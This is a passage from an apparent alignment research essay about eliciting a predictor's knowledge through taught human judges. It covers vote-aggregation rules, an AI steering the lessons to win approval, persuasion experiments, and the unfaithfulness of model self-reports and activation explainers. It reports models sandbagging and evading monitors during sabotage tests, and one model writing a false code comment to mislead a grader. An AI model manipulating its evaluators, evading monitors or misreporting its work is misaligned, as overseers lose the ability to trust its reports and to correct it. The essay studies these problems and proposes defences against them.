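The team can also tell the judges that the order of their lessons seems to have affected their verdicts, and let them reconsider. When a reader suggested doing this with the philosophers, Schwitzgebel replied that it might reduce the effect, or increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that answers could become stable without being closer to the truth.

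*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) helps separate two of the remaining possibilities. It proposes that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky called this their extrapolated volition and expected it to be unclear in several ways. *Spread* means that the extrapolation gives unpredictable or random results, such as a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that the extrapolated person contradicts herself, as when she doesn't want the banana if she has it but wants it if she doesn't. He also used *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

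The split on Question 2 is spread, because each judge has a settled answer that varies with the learning path. The problem would be muddle if one judge told the owner, "This is your grandmother's diamond," and then agreed that the grandmother's diamond no longer existed. Training more judges would show how large the spread is, but it wouldn't make that judge consistent. The team would have to ask that judge separate questions about the atoms and the design.

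### Choosing a rule

If the judges still disagree once the team knows why, it needs a rule for turning their verdicts into an answer.

Under **unanimity over acceptable paths**, an answer is correct only if judges endorse it after every acceptable course of lessons. By this rule, "yes" is correct for Question 1, and neither "yes" nor "no" is correct for Question 2. As with the choice of judges, the team has to say what makes a course acceptable before it sees any verdicts. Reasonable requirements are that the lessons contain no known falsehoods, that judges can ask questions and take breaks, and that they pass the tests from the last two sections.

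Careless mistakes can easily prevent unanimity in a large group. If each of 60 judges has an independent 1% chance of making one on an easy question, all 60 will be right only about 55% of the time. Even when a small group is unanimous, its answer may be wrong. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a related point about moral reasoning in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who starts out convinced that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. She could make these adjustments perfectly and still end up with an unreasonable view. Six judges who start from the same mistake about cameras could likewise agree on a wrong answer after every course of lessons.

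**One acceptable path is enough.** Under this test, which comes from the reply to the critic, an answer passes if judges would endorse it after at least one acceptable course. Only "yes" passes for Question 1, while both answers pass for Question 2. The rule is therefore useful for rejecting clear errors, but not for choosing between the answers that remain.

**Majority.** With one vote for each order, "yes" wins Question 1 by six to none and Question 2 by four to two. Majority voting is a good way to reduce random errors about a fact. If five judges each have an independent 80% chance of being right about the camera, a majority will be right about 94% of the time. The advantage disappears if the judges make the same mistakes because they took the same lessons.

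The majority on Question 2 also depends on how the team happened to divide the course. Suppose the team splits the atoms lesson into two shorter ones, and judges still answer "no" exactly when an atoms lesson comes first. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 now lead to "yes" and 12 to "no". If the team splits the lesson into three, 72 of the 120 orders lead to "no". The majority has reversed, although the judges have learned the same things about the same stone. Giving the orders unequal weights would avoid this only if somebody could justify the weights.

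**The learner's own views on how she should be taught.** Yudkowsky wanted people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and the team can apply the same idea to lessons. Suppose a judge says at the start that she wants to learn what happened to the stone overnight before she hears any theory about what makes things the same. The team would then teach her about atoms first, and both orders that start with atoms lead to "no". If she has no preference, all six orders remain.

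This rule respects the kind of wish that the critic says averaging ignores. But the judge chooses before she knows how the lessons will change her. If the team asks again afterward, each judge may approve of the starting point she had, whether atoms or signals, so her preference would depend on the path too. Asking how she would want to choose her preference raises the same question again.

**Abstention.** The team sets a threshold in advance, such as 90% agreement within every group of judges. If the judges reach it, the reporter should give their answer. Otherwise, it should tell the owner that the question is unsettled and what the judges agree on. For Question 1, the reporter answers "yes". For Question 2, the judges agree that the stone has the same design but new atoms, and that whether this makes it the same diamond depends on what the owner meant.

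Yudkowsky's proposal treats disagreement similarly. He later explained that he used "coherent" to mean that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, not to predict that they will. If the extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than decide for itself. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that, after enough extrapolation, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about other things.

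The table gives the result of each rule for the six orders.

| Rule | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity over acceptable paths | Yes | Neither "yes" nor "no" |
| One acceptable path is enough | Only "yes" passes | Both "yes" and "no" pass |
| Majority | Yes, 6 to 0 | Yes, 4 to 2 |
| The learner's own views (she asks to start with atoms) | Yes | No |
| Abstention below 90% agreement | Yes | "Unsettled: the same design in new atoms" |

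Every rule gives the same answer to Question 1, so the team can rely on that answer without deciding which rule is best, provided the lessons left out nothing important. If the judges had disagreed about the camera, the team should have visited the room before counting any votes. For Question 2, I would choose abstention. Majority rule would give the owner a "yes" that the team could have turned into a "no" by redesigning its course. An AI could do the same if it were allowed to choose the lessons.

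The drawback is that abstention leaves the owner without the answer she asked for. She could wait for a wiser judge, or try to work out what she herself would say after ideal lessons, but they might lead her to either answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and often have to create themselves here and now. Similarly, on a small scale, once the judges have told the owner about the atoms and the design, she can decide whether to go on calling the stone her grandmother's.

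## Preventing the AI from choosing the lessons that favor it

When a team assigns courses to its judges by lottery, a misleading course does limited harm because few judges take it. It can do far more harm if the AI under examination chooses the course. Suppose one course in a hundred would lead a judge to answer "yes" to Question 1, whether the camera shows the real room, while the screen is showing last week's footage. A judge with a randomly drawn course has a 1% chance of making this mistake. But suppose the AI can forecast what she would say after each of 500 courses, and that the courses mislead her independently of one another. The chance that it finds at least one misleading course is

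> 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

On average it would find five, and it needs only one.

A real search would be less effective. If the 500 courses are 50 courses with trivial variations, the chance falls to about 39%. The AI's forecasts may also be wrong. If they are correct 90% of the time, a course that the AI expects to mislead the judge does so only about 8% of the time, which is still eight times the rate for a random course. A team that tries 20 random courses has about an 82% chance of finding none that misleads anyone.

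This can happen even if nobody builds the AI to deceive. The vault's search procedure chooses the actions whose forecast video people like best. If the developers instead score plans by whether the judge approves after being taught, and the AI writes her lessons, the search chooses the lessons along with the actions. A plan that guards the diamond and wins her approval 90% of the time scores lower than one that removes the diamond and includes lessons after which she approves 99% of the time.

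### Whose approval should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this incentive with a model in which an AI's actions can change the person who evaluates them. A function *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores each action, and θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects the evaluation, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

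In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea at first, so he scores the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at +100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories ten times, the total is 800. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

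Scoring everything by Bob's initial views would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would have led the AI to keep him one. The vault's team faces the same choice. If the owner scores the answers before anyone has taken a lesson, the AI gains nothing by steering the lessons. But she will also reject a correct "no" whenever recognizing the fault requires the AI's concepts, which is why the team wanted a judge who had learned them.

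Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. They find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, the best action is to do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a course in camera electronics may reverse a judge's opinion just as completely as conspiracy theories reversed Bob's. The size of the change alone is therefore not enough to identify manipulation.

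### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues devote an appendix to manipulation that its target can't recognize, even afterward. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has carefully chosen to promote paperclips. Five years later, the viewer concludes that paperclips are great and dedicates his time to making them. He can examine his deliberation and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that judged outcomes by his final opinion would count the paperclips as a success and help him make more.

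As with the tiny machines in Bob's brain, a reporter limited to narrow questions may treat the scheme as noise and give no warning. The proposed remedy therefore doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. It relies on the fact that such manipulation is rare unless somebody selects actions very carefully. Before he watches anything, the viewer has no strong preference among the advertisements he might see and would be equally willing to defer to any of the future selves they might produce. Almost all of those selves would think a world devoted to paperclips was bad. Only the self who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees, so the AI should not act on that self's conclusion.

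In the vault example, the team could list 100 courses that look equally good to the owner before anyone takes them. If judges say "yes" after the course the AI chose but "no" after 95 of the others, the team should suspect that the AI chose its course because it leads judges to say "yes". But the team can't train judges on all 100 courses, so it would need forecasts of most of the verdicts. If the same AI makes those forecasts, this check works only if it makes them honestly.

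The manipulator may also be an outsider. In that case, according to Christiano and colleagues, the comparison has to include worlds in which the outsider acted differently, as well as worlds in which the viewer's own AI did. They hope that an AI as sophisticated as the attacker could reason about those worlds. A less capable AI might be able to reason about the attacker only in general terms, and they call it "plausible but far from certain" that this would be enough. Questions about what other agents might have done could remain open even after somebody solves narrow ELK.

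### When most paths lead people astray

The paper that proposes this remedy also gives a counterexample to it. Suppose people can reason well only in the air they are adapted to. In slightly different atmospheres they go mad, but so slowly that an outside observer can't tell. People would go mad in most of the atmospheres an AI might compare. If the AI trusted the average, it would treat the mad conclusions as correct and the sane ones as a suspicious exception.

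Christiano and colleagues respond by making the average a presumption that other arguments can override. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people have lived in until now. They don't accept the argument that a situation would have happened by default, because the default may include manipulation by somebody else. The AI could keep people's surroundings familiar where possible, and change them slowly where not, without having to understand why unfamiliar air harms people.

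The vault example shows that familiarity isn't always a good guide either. Suppose only one of the 100 courses covers the unknown property of transistors. The judge who takes that course is right that the diamond is gone, but the judges who take the other 99 say it is in the room. Averaging their answers would give the wrong result, and so would favoring familiar courses, because hers is the least familiar.

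Unlike the paperclip enthusiast, this judge can make claims that other people can test. She can predict which memory cells will change overnight, and somebody can look at the pedestal. An unusual verdict on Question 1 is therefore a reason to inspect the room before giving her less weight. An inspection won't help with Question 2, whether this is the diamond the owner put there. The comparison can show that the AI chose an unusual course of lessons, but not that the usual answer is right.

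Comparing paths also leaves the AI with a reason to make people easy to please. To remove it, Christiano and colleagues would separate the person who evaluates a possible future from the people who live in it. If a plan would turn tomorrow's owner into someone who approves of everything, her approval wouldn't raise its score, because the evaluator lives in a different possible future. The evaluator asks the current AI what it predicts will happen. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of anyone in the future she evaluates. The separation also fails if the AI can influence the evaluator, since misleading her would then benefit the AI as much as misleading the owner did before.

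### A chain of slightly wiser successors

The endorsement standard relies on a single large hypothetical change, from a person who knows none of the predictor's concepts to a judge who has learned them all. Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that proceeds in small steps. The owner considers people who could make decisions for her, most of them possible versions of herself tomorrow. She looks only at what happens to them in the next 24 hours. For example, she will probably prefer a version who ate to one who missed a meal. The person she picks then chooses a successor in the same way, and so on. Eventually a delegate may understand questions that the owner can't, and the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

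This approach is attractive because nobody has to say in advance what a fully taught judge should think, and each person only has to recognize someone slightly wiser, or at least no worse.

Mistakes can accumulate in several ways. A delegate may choose a poor successor, or the AI may mispredict what a later delegate would say, since most of the delegates don't exist when it makes the prediction. The search for a favorite can also introduce errors. If the AI presents the owner with 500 possible successors, the one who looks best may look that way because of a flaw she can't see. In a note, the authors call this problem adverse selection and suggest that delegating to a probability distribution over people may sometimes be better than delegating to one favorite.

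The damage also depends on whether the mistakes point in the same direction. Suppose each delegate's standards differ from her predecessor's by one unit, too little for either to object. If the shifts are equally likely to go either way, the typical distance from the starting point after 100 steps is about ten units, the square root of 100. If a teacher pushes the same way every time, the distance is 100 units. The individual steps are the same size in both cases, so the owner can't tell the cases apart by checking single steps and would have to compare delegates who are many steps apart.

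Christiano and colleagues regard this risk as essentially inevitable. People without AI also make daily choices that affect who they will become, and they rely on the same "bucket brigade" to reach good conclusions eventually. This is a reasonable reply to someone who demands a guarantee, but people without AI don't usually have a teacher who can compare hundreds of ways their next day could go and choose among them.

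### How far a short conversation moves people

The closest evidence on how well an AI could steer its judges comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

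The researchers gave the human persuaders strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the ordinary online workers. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control conversations and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
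| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. In the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

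A fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In these experiments, the debaters and canvassers competed with the AI to persuade other people, so the results don't show how easily an AI could persuade a champion debater, or a judge who has studied the predictor for a year. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Knowledge therefore seems to offer only a little protection against the AI's extra persuasiveness.

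The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05).

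Most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions or the effect of either on donations. Earlier experiments that checked sooner found more of the effect left. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. A team could therefore ask its judges for their verdicts again some months after the last lesson. But a year of lessons would give the AI many chances to renew its influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

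### What opinions can tell us about facts

Answers to policy questions can't be checked against a known right answer. When a participant changes his mind about a tax, the size of the change doesn't show whether he heard a good argument that was new to him or gave in to a large number of claims. Question 2 is similar, because no one can show that a judge is mistaken when he comes to see the rebuilt stone as the same diamond. For Question 1, we need evidence about questions with right and wrong answers.

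In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz that included trivia and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They told the quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful and didn't allow them to search the web.

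Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. The truth clearly mattered, since people followed Claude about twice as often when it argued for the right answer, but Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it argued for the wrong one.

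Quiz takers agreed with Claude more often than with human persuaders, but their agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that an answer was right. Persuaders were equally likely to be assigned a right or a wrong answer, so an answer that a quiz taker accepted from a human was right about 71% of the time (85.1 out of 85.1 + 35.4), compared with about 66% for an answer accepted from Claude.

The vault's judge has passed an exam and can visit the room, which the quiz takers could not do. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while humans did not, and they suggest that people grew wary once the AI had proved unreliable. But such wariness depends on catching some errors. If an AI taught honestly about everything the judge could check and steered her only on a question she couldn't check, she would have no reason for suspicion.

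### Safeguards and the signs of their failure

One safeguard is to use a teacher with no stake in the verdict. A human teacher would receive the same fee whatever the judge concludes. Developers would reward an AI teacher for how well the judge scores on staged cases with known answers, and never for whether she approves a plan. A second copy of the vault's AI doesn't qualify if both copies learned from the same approvals.

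The team can look for a hidden stake by giving the teacher pairs of invented vaults that differ only in which answer would get a plan approved. A different judge takes the lessons for each vault. If the judges' verdicts tend to match the answer that wins approval, the safeguard is failing. With a neutral teacher, among 20 pairs in which the two verdicts differ, both verdicts should match the approval-winning answers in about ten pairs, and would do so in 16 or more only about 0.6% of the time. The invented vaults have to be realistic, because an AI that can recognize them may steer judges only in the real one.

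The team can also fix the lessons before anyone knows the question, and then draw each judge's course by lot. Fixing the lessons early would not be enough by itself, because the owner asks Question 1 every morning and the AI can easily anticipate it. With the lottery, if one course in a hundred is misleading, each judge has a 1% chance of getting a misleading course however many courses the AI has searched, provided the AI didn't write the list. One warning sign is a syllabus with weeks of material that no exam task requires but that bears on a question somebody later asks. For example, three weeks on how things survive a change of matter would look suspicious if the owner then asked Question 2.

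When the team discovers that a fixed syllabus lacks something important, such as the lesson on transistors, it can give the new lesson to a random half of the judges. If only that half changes its verdict, and neither a staged case nor a visit to the room confirms the new verdict, the AI may have used the added lesson to steer those judges.

One of two opposing teachers makes the best case for "yes" and the other for "no", and each can point out what the other leaves out. (Developers can also use such debates to train a reporter.) Both teachers need the same limits on length and speed, and the judge needs time to check their claims. Otherwise she may simply side with whoever makes more of them. The team can test whether judges follow the evidence by having the teachers swap sides on staged cases, with a new judge for each version. If judges keep siding with the same teacher after the swap,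 they are responding to the teacher's skill. Two copies of one AI may well leave out the same thing, so the examiners can also plant a fault in the camera that both teachers have the information to find. If neither mentions it, that is another sign of failure.

Finally, the team can compare the taught judges with people who have had no contact with the teacher. Good lessons also change some verdicts, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the lessons were biased. Someone other than the AI should therefore write a plain account of what the taught judges claim to have found, and the team should give it to the untaught judges and let them inspect the room. If the claim is true, the untaught judges should become more likely to agree. If they still disagree about something they can inspect, the team should suspect the lessons.

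This check fails if untaught judges accept whatever they read. To test for that, the team can slip in a few accounts from volunteers who agreed to take a deliberately misleading course, such as one that teaches them to treat old footage as live. If the untaught judges approve those accounts as readily as the others, the team can't rely on their approval of the real ones.

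## Checking that what was taught is true of the model

A team can choose its courses at random, keep the syllabus from the AI, and still teach something false about the predictor. Suppose the predictor has a variable, K, that is on whenever a certain motor has corrupted the camera's memory and frozen the picture. The lesson writers misinterpret K and teach that it is on when the camera brightens its picture to make up for fading light.

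K usually comes on at dusk, when nothing in the room is moving, and a frozen picture stays as bright as it was while the room gets darker. Both accounts therefore lead to the same forecast of what the screen will show, so a judge who learned the wrong one can still forecast well. She can also pass the rest of the mastery test if nobody thought to stage this fault.

One morning K is on, and a thief is standing beside an empty pedestal in the room. The owner asks Question 1, whether the camera shows the real room. The judge says yes, because she thinks the picture is live and only a little brighter than the room. Judges who took other courses agree with her, because every course used the same description of K.

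### A good story and a true one

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The brightening story is plausible, since cameras do brighten dim pictures, but it isn't faithful.

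They warn that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a court uses a model to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Given such an explanation, the court would rely on reasoning that the model never used.

An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to a model's answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what mattered to the model's answer.

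For anyone who treats endorsement as evidence, the damage is easy to calculate. Endorsement changes the odds that an answer is correct by a single ratio:

> odds after = odds before × (chance she endorses it if correct ÷ chance she endorses it if incorrect)

When K is on, the judge calls the picture live whether or not it is. The two chances are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the owner learns nothing from her endorsement. Someone who uses the endorsement standard as a definition would have to say that her verdict doesn't count because she hasn't learned the model's ontology.

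Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. This is a good objection to asking judges whether an explanation seems right, but a weaker one to asking them what the explanation predicts and then checking their answers against what the model does.

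Plausibility may still be some evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models whose explanations scored higher for plausibility also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness. But the sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, scored the plausibility. Measures of faithfulness also rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

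### How well people know what they understand

The judge probably can't detect the problem by asking herself how well she understands K. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand mechanisms better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarizes their experiment, in which participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

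People reported less understanding of mechanisms after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that trust in an authority could make this overestimation worse, which is a reason for care when the teacher is an impressive AI.

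The team can therefore ask the judge to write out every step from K to the screen before she gives a verdict. That will expose gaps in what she knows, but she could still pass with a false story that has no gaps, since she can explain the brightening fluently from start to finish.

### What models write about their own reasoning

The easiest way to get lessons about a model is to take them from its own account of what it did. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehavior, and a model's *monitorability* is roughly how well they can detect misbehavior this way.

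Models may be becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the change as a "substantial decrease".

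OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in the written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. The findings therefore don't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use, though they make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence than it used to be.

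Even a model with no tendency to conceal may be able to report only part of what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its activations that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a reportable part, built from a few of these directions, and a remainder. The reportable part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

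The researchers tested which part of the representation controls what the model says. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, they swapped either the reportable part or the remainder for the matching part of another sport's representation. Swapping the reportable part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

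The 93% is a share of variance, not of knowledge, so we can't conclude that the model is unable to report 93% of what it knows. The reportable part also seems to matter for more than speech, since the model struggled with complex reasoning when the researchers suppressed it. But a model can use information without having it ready to report. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the reportable concepts only when they asked for the part of speech. A predictor might similarly use the state of the camera's memory in every forecast without having that information ready to report.

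Two Anthropic studies from 2025 found models giving accounts that didn't match what they had done. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

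*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 plus 9 makes 15 and they carry the 1. Anyone who knows arithmetic would endorse that explanation as a correct way to add, but it doesn't describe how the model got its answer.

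Earlier work had shown the basic problem. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always A. Models began to choose A for the next question and wrote reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then asked people to check the models' answers under a time limit. The training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems, but it didn't make the models better at the tasks.

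Both lines of research have since moved to stronger systems. The hint experiments extend Turpin's finding to models trained to reason at length, and the persuasion experiments in the last section show how well newer models can argue for wrong answers. Some researchers now translate a model's activations directly instead of relying on what it writes.

### Putting activations into words

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such oracles for four models, using about a million examples, and applied the oracles to those models and to altered versions of them. A team could ask an oracle directly what K stands for. But according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), current oracles give made-up or vague answers, and there is no good way to verify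 that their answers are faithful.

A tool's answers about a target model may also reflect knowledge that didn't come from that model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools. Patchscopes inserts the target model's activations into a prompt for a second model, the describer. LIT trains the describer to answer questions about activations. On a common set of test questions, a model given only the original text, without the target's activations, did as well as the better tool. Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that a tool has extracted any information from inside the target.

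Li and colleagues then taught models facts about imaginary people, such as their favorite foods, and varied which model had learned them. The table shows the tools' average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Only the describer | 37% | 27% |

A faithful describer would do well in the top row and score zero in the bottom row, but these did the reverse. They were also about as accurate when the target had none of the facts as when it had them, which suggests that their answers came from the describers themselves rather than from the target. Some of the correct answers in the lower rows could be luck, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question. The models were also small. But these caveats don't easily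 explain the zeros in the top row.

*Natural language autoencoders* are meant to avoid this problem by training without labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both begin as copies of the model whose activations are being described. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward for the description. Their autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

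Other evidence has supported some of the method's suggestions. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate technique that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported this explanation.

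In another case, during a training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a type of command its instructions forbade and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader. The model's visible output did not mention this aim. If the descriptions are right, this was attempted deception, which goes further than the earlier finding that people accept more wrong answers from models trained on approval.

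But the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important claims by other means.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method can't fix this. For example, in the description "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first half may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second half, which is about what the activation does, can be false without lowering the score. In the vault, "something about the camera's picture at dusk" might identify K well enough for a good reconstruction, even if the rest of the sentence is wrong about brightening.

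Newer versions improve on some of these points. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give activations from several layers and earlier positions to the describer. They also end its training with a short phase that rewards true claims about the text and penalizes false ones. This reduced false claims. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

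They also found evidence that the descriptions can draw out knowledge a model doesn't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for facts such as an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model can find such information without the descriptions.

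The causes of a model's answers were harder to find. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct options in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the next one. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judging model to infer from the descriptions whether the mark had caused the answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several such tools were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

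For the vault, these tools are a good way to get candidate accounts of K. The candidates then need testing, which the team can do in three steps.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

An explanation of K implies that changing K will have certain effects. The team can write down those effects, change K in a copy of the predictor, and compare them with what happens.

Šekrst and Geld base this check on an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the answer, the swap should have made no difference.

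In the vault, the team could find 20 moments when a door is about to open in front of the camera, switch K on in a copy of the predictor, and look at the forecast video for each. If the lessons are right about K, the forecast will show the door opening in a brighter picture. If K stands for a frozen picture, the door will stay shut. If it stays shut in 18 of the 20 forecasts, the lessons are wrong about K, however sensible they sound. As a control, the team should change an unrelated variable by the same amount and confirm that the door still opens.

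Even a true account may not get a perfect score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar edit on a model that was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked only about half the time. They suggest the plan may have been spread over several positions, or the edit may have been made at the wrong layer.

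An intervention also tests only what it was designed to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded", which made a model more likely to give odd numbers. They took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief of the model's. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect if the description had captured a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. Similarly, the door test rules out brightening, but the door would also stay shut on the screen if K meant that the camera was replaying last week's footage. To separate those accounts, the team could add movement to last week's footage and see whether the forecast reproduces it.

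### Planting a fact

The second step tests the describer, the tool or person that supplied the explanation. The team teaches a copy of the predictor something the describer couldn't guess, such as that a green bulb by the door means the camera's clock is running 11 minutes slow. The team then asks the describer to describe the relevant activations.

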